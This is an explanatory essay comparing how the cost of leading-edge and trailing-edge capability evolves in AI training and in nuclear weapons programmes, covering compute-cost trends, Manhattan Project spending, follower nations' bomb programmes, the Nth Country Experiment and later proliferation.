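# Costly leading edges and cheap trailing edges in nuclear weapons, medicines, supercomputers and AI

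## The cost of the best and the cost of a fixed level

In several technologies, the best version has become steadily more expensive to produce, while versions that were once the best have become cheap. Nuclear weapons, medicines, supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI) all show some form of this pattern, though to very different degrees. The pattern affects who can afford the most powerful version of a technology and how long only a few have it.

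The *leading edge* is the best capability anyone has at a given date. The *trailing edge* is capability that was once the best and that many actors can now obtain. *Frontier cost* is the cost of reaching the leading edge at a given date, so its target moves every year. *Fixed-capability cost* is the cost, at a given date, of reaching one unchanging level of performance. The *catch-up lag* is the time between the first actor reaching a level and a named group of followers reaching it.

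The two costs can easily move in opposite directions. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and the leading developer uses a hundred times as much of it, the leader's bill rises tenfold, while anyone content with the old result pays a tenth of the old price. AI training has roughly followed this pattern. According to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, training costs rose because developers' use of compute (the processing power that goes into a model) grew faster than its price fell.

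*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months, while the cost of training a model to any given level was falling about a thousandfold in five years. If both trends started from $100 million, CNAS's rough figure for the full cost of a frontier model at the time, and held for five years, a frontier model would then cost $6.4 billion and matching the original one would cost $100,000. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and CNAS did not expect the growth in compute to continue indefinitely.

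The price of using a finished model has also fallen for a fixed level of performance and risen at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run language models through standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The price of running the frontier models of the time rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were bigger and did more reasoning per question.

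Cheaper access to old capabilities is not enough alone for followers to catch up with the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every actor, including the richest, more performance for the same money. The biggest spender therefore stays ahead and keeps discovering new capabilities first, unless performance reaches a ceiling.

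### Why a follower may pay less, and why it may not

A follower knows from the start that the thing can be done, which the pioneer did not. This removes much of the risk of spending all the money and getting nothing, and it makes the money easier to raise. The follower can also skip much of the *first-of-a-kind cost*, which is spending on dead ends, parallel attempts and discovery that nobody needs to repeat. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work.

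Waiting also saves money, because inputs get cheaper. Pilz and his co-authors note that training an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows, to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute such falls to better hardware, whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the compute needed about every nine months. Over four years, those rates compound to a fall of about 160-fold, close to the actual fall of about 200-fold.

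None of this helps a follower who cannot get a scarce material. A *chokepoint* is an input scarce and visible enough that controlling it slows followers. Weapons-grade uranium is the classic example, and governments have tried to make advanced AI chips another.

The law can have the same effect even when anyone can buy the materials. However little a *generic drug* (a copy of an approved medicine) costs to make, its maker cannot sell it until patents and other legal protections have ended or a challenger has overcome them.

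A follower may have the money, the materials and the legal right, and still lack the skill or organisation. This barrier is easy to underrate because published descriptions include so little of the know-how. It seems to be large in AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Part of this efficiency is proprietary, so capability may spread more slowly than the falling averages suggest.

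### How long the wait is

Suppose a capability costs C today, a follower has a budget B, and the cost falls by a factor r every year. After T years the cost is C divided by r to the power T. Setting that equal to B and taking logarithms gives the wait:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

Take a capability that costs $1 billion and a follower with $1 million.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Time for the cost to halve | Wait from $1 billion to $1 million |
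|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 18 months | about 15 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |

The slowest rate is the popular version of Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips. A rate of 3 is close to what Gundlach and his co-authors attribute to better algorithms alone, and 6 is near the low end of their range for the overall fall in price. The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a larger budget shortens it less than one might expect. At r = 3, a follower with $10 million still waits 4.2 years.

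The formula can also be used to calculate the annual rate from a known fall in cost. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), said he could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

Most cases are less clean, and r is the least certain part of any such calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, from 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A thousandfold fall takes almost exactly ten halvings, so the central estimate implies a wait of 7 years and the interval a wait of just under 4 to nearly 12 years, without counting any fall in hardware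 prices. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a wider range of estimates, from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall each year. At sixtyfold, the wait is about twenty months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much capability a fixed training budget gains in a year, and its answers differ by a factor of sixteen.

There is also no good reason to expect a single r. When Gundlach and his co-authors sorted models by their score on a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of models in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price in the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The rate may also depend on the follower's scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the gains in training efficiency appear only at large scale. Developers who kept scaling up gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers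 gained little beyond what better hardware gave them. If so, a rate measured at large scale overstates how quickly costs fall for small developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) partly counters this by suggesting that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might find methods suited to small budgets if those were all they had.

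The formula has no term for skill, either. At r = 3, a follower that is 61 times less efficient waits an extra 3.7 years. The formula also has no term for a chokepoint, although a partial one can be included as a cost penalty. CNAS estimated that by 2027 a developer restricted to older, export-compliant chips might pay about ten times as much for training, if the controls stayed at the same threshold and were as effective as possible. Better algorithms halve the computing requirement every eight or nine months, which alone would offset a tenfold penalty in a little over two years. That fits CNAS's conclusion that such developers would trail the frontier by two to three years. Under a total block, whether physical or legal, the follower waits as long as the block lasts.

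In the other direction, the follower may not need to build anything. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. After a developer publishes one, the cost of obtaining its capability drops almost immediately to the cost of running the model, so r hardly matters.

The formula's last omission is the leader's progress. It gives the wait for today's best model, but next year's best will have cost more. If frontier cost grows by a factor g a year, the wait for a follower on a constant budget lengthens by ln(g)/ln(r) years each year, or about seven months on the CNAS trends. The follower gets better models every year but still falls further behind the leader.

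### What copying costs in ordinary industry

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) is the usual baseline for the cost of imitation. Economists had long argued about how cheap copying was, and Edwin Mansfield described this as the first empirical study of the question. The three collected data on 48 new products from major firms in the north-eastern United States, choosing both firms and products more or less at random. *コピーの実態* (Nishimura [西村], 2018), a Japanese review of research on copying, counts among them 19 chemical products, 16 drugs and 13 electronics and machinery products. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the 48. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would require.

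Imitation cost, in this study, covers everything up to the launch: applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, and the cost of inventing around any patent. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators paid on average about 65% of what the innovator had paid and took about 70% of the time. For about half the products, however, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about one in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing. This was often because patents do not disclose the know-how that the innovator had built up through long experience with related products.

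Patents usually added little to the cost of imitation. The firms' median estimate was that a patent had raised the imitator's cost by 11%, and rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The median increase was about 30% for drugs, against 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. It is usually fairly quick and cheap to work out what a new drug contains, so drug makers rely more on patents to hold off imitators. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, gives estimates for 33 products. A patent added less than 20% to the imitator's cost for 23 of them, but at least doubled it for six. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying easier by forcing them to reveal a secret.

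A later survey, Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* (1991), found a similar pattern, with a larger gap between patented and unpatented work. It reports median cost ratios of about 80% for major patented innovations and 50% for major unpatented ones.

Coming second therefore saves a fairly modest amount. Waiting about five months would give the same 35% saving at r = 3, and waiting eleven months would do so at r = 1.59. Mansfield and his co-authors compared an innovator with imitators who mostly followed within a few years, so their ratio reflects the dead ends that imitators avoided but little of the long fall in input prices. Their products were also small projects compared with a bomb programme, and only 12 of the 48 had cost more than $5 million to develop. Ordinary imitation doesn't explain a thousandfold fall in cost, and time is the obvious candidate.

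### Absolute and relative capability

How much a cheap trailing edge matters depends on what the capability is for. An *absolute capability* has the same effect regardless of what others have. For example, a refrigerator keeps milk fresh whatever model the neighbours own. The value of a *relative capability* depends on being ahead of rivals or defenders, just as a $500 bid wins an auction only if nobody else bids more.

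An absolute capability remains just as effective as it gets cheaper. A drug that cures an infection still cures it after the price has fallen by 99%. A relative capability can lose its value before its price comes down. Pilz and his co-authors classify AI models for trading, law and entertainment as relative capabilities, where a slight lead may bring outsized rewards. Software that reads handwritten digits is closer to an absolute capability. It has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and further improvement would make little difference.

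Dangerous capabilities are harder to classify. A model that finds flaws in software is less of a threat if defenders with a better model have already fixed them, so the danger depends on how the two models compare. Pilz and his colleagues warn that in biotechnology, attack may have such an advantage over defence that even a superior model gives little protection. An old capability would then stay dangerous, and the waiting-time formula would give the date at which a small budget could buy it.

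### Why these three cases

Writers on AI policy already draw on nuclear history. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its nuclear analogy on the physical side of frontier training, which is scarce, costly and detectable. It also cites pharmaceuticals as another industry where governments regulate products that are both useful and hazardous.

The historical cases also differ in what held followers back, which is the better reason for comparing them. The obstacle was mainly a material for nuclear weapons, largely the law for medicines and, for most buyers, the price for supercomputers. Supercomputers are the most similar to AI in their inputs, and they have an unusually good measure in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, begun in 1993, of the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results. The records for all three technologies cover half a century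 or more. The AI record is much shorter, since the estimate from 231 language models begins in 2012 and the dollar costs of the ImageNet classifier begin in 2017. The three historical technologies are well documented but not a random sample, so they are better evidence of how an obstacle holds followers back than of how often this happens.

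## The first atomic bombs and the first countries to follow, 1942–1967

The United States began building an atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested their own by the end of 1964. Each country needed a workable design and a supply of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split to release the energy. The material cost far more than the design, so publishing, stealing or rediscovering the design lowered the bomb's cost less than one might expect.

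### What the Manhattan Project bought

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to a 1998 cost study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The last column below shows the part of each sum spent on plant rather than operations. Its figures come from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which does not define either term.

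| Site or purpose | Millions of then-year dollars | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
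| Heavy water plants (a reserve option) | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80% of the project's spending went on plants for making fissile material. Los Alamos, which dominates popular accounts, cost 4%. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more a product of industrial production than of scientific research. On this view, Germany never came close to a bomb during the war because it never turned its physicists' knowledge, however extensive, into an industrial programme.

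The Manhattan Project spent much of its money on doing the same job in several ways. Oak Ridge had three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, which cost $512 million, $478 million and $16 million. Hanford made plutonium, an alternative to enriched uranium. The project built the heavy water plants in case the Hanford reactors did not work as designed, but made little use of the heavy water during the war.

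If the project's leaders had known from the start that plutonium alone would be enough, they might have spent only about $675 million, or 36% of the actual total. That covers Hanford, all the raw materials, Los Alamos, research and overhead. This estimate is rough because the uranium plants used some of those raw materials and Hanford relied on some of the work at Oak Ridge. Even so, it suggests that a follower who knew what to skip might have saved well over half, while still building its own version of Hanford. The industrial imitators in Mansfield's study saved an average of 35%.

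### The first bomb and the next one

Brookings also gives an often-quoted average cost of $5 billion per bomb, in 1996 dollars. It divided the $20 billion spent up to August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced: the test device, the two bombs dropped on Japan and one unused bomb. This average is a poor guide to what a bomb cost, because the plants went on producing material for more bombs.

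The United States had nine nuclear weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a history by the political scientist David Holloway. Dividing the cost through the end of 1945 by 56 gives $385 million each, in 1996 dollars. Dividing the same cost by the 1953 stockpile of 1,169 would give $18 million. The average depends mainly on which year's stockpile is used, and neither figure is the price of a bomb, because both leave out what the government spent on running and enlarging the plants after 1945.

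A better measure is the cost of one more bomb once the plants existed. Operations cost $508 million of the wartime total, or $127 million for each of the first four devices, not adjusted for inflation. That is probably still too high, because it includes the cost of getting unfamiliar plants to work. Wellerstein, who discussed the problem with Stephen Schwartz, the editor of the Brookings study, reports that nobody at the time really kept track of the information needed to calculate the cost properly.

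The wartime bill therefore included the first-of-a-kind cost of parallel attempts as well as the cost of one complete set of plants, which every new nuclear power had to pay. Once the plants were built, each additional bomb cost only its materials, labour and energy.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists before the war and started a uranium project in September 1942, but it gave the project few resources until the Americans bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 20 August 1945 Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers over the rest of the economy. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 (Shamberg 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*).

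The Soviet device was a copy of an American one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. Accounts differ on how much time this saved. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in Soviet academic institutes, cites an estimate of one year from Russian publications. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of two or three years.

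Some of the disagreement is about who deserves credit for the Soviet bomb. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers claimed it for themselves rather than the physicists. The bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, confirmed that the first one followed the American design, but insisted that stolen papers could produce nothing without capable scientists and an industry behind them. The physicists' own design gave him some evidence. They had set it aside to copy the American one, and when they tested it in 1951, it was about half the weight of the copy and twice as powerful.

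Even with the espionage, the Soviet Union had to build an industry, and it still pursued some dead ends. According to *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* (Artemov [Артёмов], 2020), a Russian study of why the project succeeded, the project's leaders deliberately ran rival approaches side by side to make the teams compete. They opened one enrichment plant at the end of 1950, found its method much less efficient than the alternative, and closed it. For the method that won, two engineering works developed more than 40 machine designs between 1946 and 1952, of which 17 went into production. A follower can avoid first-of-a-kind costs, but may choose to pay many of them again if it is in a hurry.

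The project also used foreign workers and uranium. By the end of 1948 about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union, although Shamberg notes that they had no part in designing the weapon. Uranium seized in Germany supplied the first research reactor. Mines in eastern Europe, where many of the workers were prisoners of war, deportees or political convicts, later provided 80% of the project's uranium.

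It is much harder to say what all this cost. Artemov gives a capital budget of 20 billion roubles for 1950–54, after the first test. A year later the government raised it to 27 billion, and actual spending was higher still. Nobody calculated the running costs. Converting these sums into dollars would mean little, because the state set prices and the project could requisition what it wanted. It once took over a half-built car factory without telling the ministry that had already spent 60 million roubles on it. Prisoners and other forced labourers at first made up more than half of the construction workforce.

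Worker numbers give a better idea of the scale. In 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. The Manhattan Project had employed up to 130,000, according to Bercegol's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*. But the CIA was guessing from outside, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work.

### Britain, France and China

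British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the Americans did not let them into the plutonium factories, so they came home knowing a lot about the cheap part of the project and much less about the expensive part. After the war the United States stopped sharing atomic information. When a secret cabinet committee discussed a British bomb in October 1946, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps opposed it because of the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted one "whatever it costs", as History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test* recounts. Bevin prevailed, and the government decided to build the bomb in January 1947, according to *What's the context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog. Britain's first test followed on 3 October 1952.

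British costs are poorly documented. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament in November 1945 that it would be very difficult to estimate the cost of the country's wartime research (Hansard, 1945). He did say that the new research station at Harwell would cost about £1 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run. The UK Defence Journal puts the bomb programme at roughly 11% of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952. The programme's total cost was slightly more than a sixth of the Ministry of Defence's budget for 1948 alone.

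French physicists began secret work on a weapon in 1939, but the Allies kept them out of the Manhattan Project. France created an atomic energy commission in October 1945, and the commission's first five-year plan, for 1952–57, was worth 38 billion francs, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*. The cabinet authorised a bomb in December 1954. The National Interest's *The Story of How France Built Nuclear Weapons* suggests that only the humiliation of the Suez crisis in 1956 settled the matter politically.

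France tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960. Theatrum Belli's *13 février 1960, la France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires* describes the bomb as considerably more efficient than its American predecessor and attributes this to knowledge accumulated since 1945. Some of that knowledge came from Atoms for Peace, an American programme that published nuclear data for civilian use.

Uranium enrichment remained expensive despite published data. France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which opened in 1967, officially cost 5,037 million francs, or $1.03 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Unofficial estimates were 6,000 million francs or more. These were new francs, each worth 100 old ones. The entire five-year plan of 1952 came to only 380 million new francs, so the plant cost about 13 times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

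These figures come from the CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs*, which compares the French plant with $2.3 billion of American spending. It cautions about such comparisons because even an accurate estimate of what American engineers, backed by American industry, would need to reproduce a foreign plant might be a poor guide to what the plant had cost a country with different skills and suppliers.

China was by far the poorest of the first five nuclear powers. It decided to build a bomb in January 1955 and received Soviet technical help from 1957, but Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

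| Country | Decision or full-scale start | First test | Years from start to test | Years after first US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | about 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | about 5 | 14.6 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.3 |

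None of the followers built a bomb faster than the United States had, even though all of them knew from the start that one would work. Mansfield's industrial imitators, by contrast, took about 70% as long as the innovator on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the followers, because the United States spent at a wartime pace that Britain, France and China did not match. The starting dates are also partly a matter of judgement. All four followers did some nuclear research before the dates in the table, so their head start was larger than the table shows.

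Much of the catch-up lag was delay in deciding to build a bomb. France and China both committed more than nine years after the first American test, and France then needed only about five years to build one. The waiting-time formula describes this history badly because these governments paid for a bomb program once they wanted a bomb enough, and there is little evidence that they were waiting for the cost to fall.

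### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much secrecy was doing to keep other countries from building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb had worked at all, and he thought that secret was already out (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

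In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon for an imaginary Nth country. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing support, but had to avoid any contact with classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes government records, they could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by a facial expression.

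The laboratory expected the work to last a year. The physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work by the laboratory's count, and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They might have finished sooner if they had chosen the easier of the two types of bomb used in 1945, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results.

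The experiment's conclusion was that a country with limited resources could design a credible weapon. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, and it attracted wide attention in 2003, when two journalists interviewed the participants. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

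Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence in the released text of the summary report that the design was a success, although many people have cited the experiment as proof that designing a bomb is easy. Using computer codes that the physicists did not have, the reviewers got results that differed from some of the physicists' numbers. The reviewers also thought that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the device would have produced a few kilotons at most, but called this a hunch. Dobson's recollection was little help, because "the same order of magnitude" could cover a very wide range.

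The documents that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 weaken this objection but do not remove it. A State Department notice of a briefing describes the design as workable. In a report on the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave around the government, Frank says that the experiment was a success and that this fact was not even classified. Officials were therefore calling it a success at the time, and the claim no longer rests on a memory from decades later. The government still withholds the technical conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell what yield the laboratory expected or exactly what it meant by success.

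Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory chose its recruits carefully, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had two decades of published work on reactors, explosives and nuclear physics, which the Los Alamos scientists had lacked. With those advantages, a few people redid much of the work that had accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost.

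The experiment did not include making fissile material, manufacturing components or assembling a device. The summary report includes an estimate of what these steps would involve and lists plutonium production as the major expense. A typical plant would cost $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The imagined country could make five to ten weapons a year.

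Those figures, presumably in mid-1960s dollars, separate the initial cost from the cost of each additional bomb more clearly than the wartime accounts do. A country would have to spend at least $60 million before it had any plutonium, then $1–2 million per weapon in running costs. Hanford's plant had cost $340 million in the 1940s, but it was a bigger complex, built in a hurry by people who had never done it before. The lower figure was also only a paper estimate, and it assumed that the country could find the engineers, the uranium and the suppliers.

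### Forecasts of spread

If $60 million and a few good physicists were enough, dozens of countries could have afforded a bomb. American analysts were already worrying about this in the 1950s, when they wrote of the "fourth country problem". After France became the fourth country with a bomb in 1960, they began to write of the "Nth country problem". President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, though he was describing a danger rather than making a firm prediction.

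The CIA had earlier made the opposite mistake. In July 1948 its analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The CIA repeated that projection in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Shamberg thinks American experts underrated both Soviet science and the ability of a command economy to concentrate everything on one goal.

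A country's apparent ability to build the bomb was a poor guide to whether it would. The Soviet government wanted the bomb badly enough to beat estimates based on its apparent industrial strength. By the end of 1967, only five countries had tested one, including China but not West Germany, Japan or Canada, which were all far richer per head.

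## Later nuclear programmes, treaties and export controls, 1968–2026

The number of nuclear powers never reached the 15 or 20 that Kennedy warned of. Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, only four more than had tested one by the end of 1967. The additional four are Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built some weapons but later destroyed them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon keep theirs. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty is one possible explanation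 for the small number of nuclear powers. Others are that the bomb stayed too expensive or too difficult to build, or that most governments didn't want one.

### What a later bomb cost

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, estimated that the cheapest route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million. This assumed that the country worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger, secret programme might cost 10 to 50 times as much, or $2–10 billion, and could still fail or be discovered. Making the fissile material was still the greatest obstacle for most countries. The report estimated that a substantial chemical arsenal would cost tens of millions of dollars.

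The $200 million is close to the estimate from the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s. The $60 million plant in that study would have cost about $270 million in 1993 dollars and could have supplied five to ten weapons a year. The two estimates don't cover quite the same things, and both were paper exercises, but they give no sign that the fixed-capability cost had fallen much in a quarter of a century. In the waiting-time formula, r was close to 1, so a follower who could not afford a bomb in 1967 gained almost nothing by waiting.

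The cost of actual programmes is harder to estimate. The durations below come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. They run from a government's decision to build a bomb until it first tests one successfully, has usable weapons without a test, or gives up. For Israel, India and North Korea, the cost column shows only one recent year's spending, taken from *Premeditated* (2026), a survey by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). That figure does not indicate what a first bomb cost. South Africa and Libya have no cost entry for lack of a comparable figure.

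| Country | Start | Years to success or abandonment | Reported cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | $1.2 billion in 2025 alone | Untested weapons |
| India | 1964 | 10 | $2.8 billion in 2025 alone | Test in 1974 |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | – | Gave up in 2003 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | $3.2 billion to $12 billion, for different periods | Weapons, tested in 1998 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | – | Weapons, later destroyed |
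| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | $0.7 billion in 2025 alone | Successful test in 2009 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | $1 billion, or $2–4 billion and up | Ended in 1991 without a bomb |

Estimates of Iraq's spending differ severalfold. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013) puts it at roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme, for a total of $2–4 billion, but also at "many billions of dollars". Neither source explains how it reached its total. The higher estimate includes the cost of secrecy and duplicate facilities, which may explain the difference. Like the Manhattan Project, Iraq paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once, even though it could have known which ones had worked elsewhere.

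More figures are available for Pakistan, but they are no better. The economist Asim Bashir Khan collected them in *The Price of Nonconventional Security* (2016). In February 1975 officials asked the prime minister for $450 million, or about $1.2 billion in 1993 dollars, to cover uranium processing, an enrichment plant and weapon design. A Pakistani official later put all spending on nuclear weapons and missiles since the early 1970s at about $3.2 billion. An online columnist estimated $12 billion for 1978–1989 alone, including $2 billion for the labour of 12,000 scientists and engineers. The 1975 request is the most specific of the three, but it shows planned rather than actual spending. Khan complains that none of the published estimates clearly explains its method or provides the data behind it.

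His own estimate covers only 2014–15. He added up the budgets of three government agencies, nuclear-related imports and the pay of 120,000 people, and got $1.1 billion, which includes some spending on civilian nuclear power. The workforce is close in size to the Manhattan Project's at its peak, but it also makes missiles.

The totals for Iraq and Pakistan, including the 1975 request, are five to sixty times the $200 million minimum. The comparison is rough because it mixes dollars of different years and programmes of different sizes. But it suggests that these governments did not manage to buy the cheapest possible bomb, and may not have wanted it.

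### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones, although the economist Thomas Schelling had predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making a bomb. Hymans counts 17 dedicated projects since 1942. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. The projects in Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil and, apparently, Syria failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

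The average of 17 years is uncertain because it comes from three very different numbers, 5, 18 and 29. South Africa was about as quick as France. North Korea's 29 years would be 26 if Hymans had counted its 2006 test, which he regards as a failure. There is stronger evidence that the success rate fell. If success had nothing to do with the starting date, the chance of all seven early projects being among the ten successes would be about 1 in 160. But that calculation assumes the list of projects is correct, and Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable. His list leaves out countries that only explored the idea of a bomb, so an early project that a government dropped quickly might not appear as a failure.

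Lack of money does not explain the failures. When their projects began, the countries that failed had an average income per head of $5,520, in 1990 international dollars, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded.

Hymans blames management. A bomb programme needs thousands of scientists and engineers to do careful work for years, and he argues that they do this best when they control it themselves. The American, Soviet, British and French governments mostly let them do so. Governments built around one powerful man ran many of the later programmes, and he could overrule the experts, divide them or promote flatterers. Such leaders were more likely to interfere the more they wanted a bomb.

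Hymans argues that China fits his account even though Mao Zedong's government had little respect for experts, because Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, protected his scientists from politics. The project finished three years ahead of its original target. Had it only finished on time, the Cultural Revolution of 1966 would probably have wrecked it. In Iraq, the leadership wore down a workforce that had started out enthusiastic. After nearly a decade, the programme had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The IAEA later estimated that, without interruption, Iraq might have had a bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early.

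McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, praised Hymans's book but also criticised it. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union and China both built bombs quickly, despite having the kind of government that is supposed to ruin a bomb programme. Their success supports the claim that good management matters, but weakens the claim that a country's institutions determine whether its programme is well managed. Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed rival explanations too early, especially how badly leaders wanted a bomb. The United States was fighting a world war when it built its first bomb, whereas Brazil's need for one faded as its security improved.

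Gaurav Kampani disputes Hymans's best case, Iraq. Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still made little progress. Iraq was short of trained people and had a weak industrial base. Bad government also does not explain why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. These are strong objections. Hymans shows convincingly that money and published knowledge were not enough, but a handful of case studies cannot establish how much of the delay came from management and how much from industry or motive.

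### Whether the technical barrier had fallen

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) seems to contradict all this. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, studied the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in some twenty countries. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic version, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Previously secret American and British government studies supported this view.

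Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools surpassed what the work required. The projects Hymans studied began to fail in the same decades.

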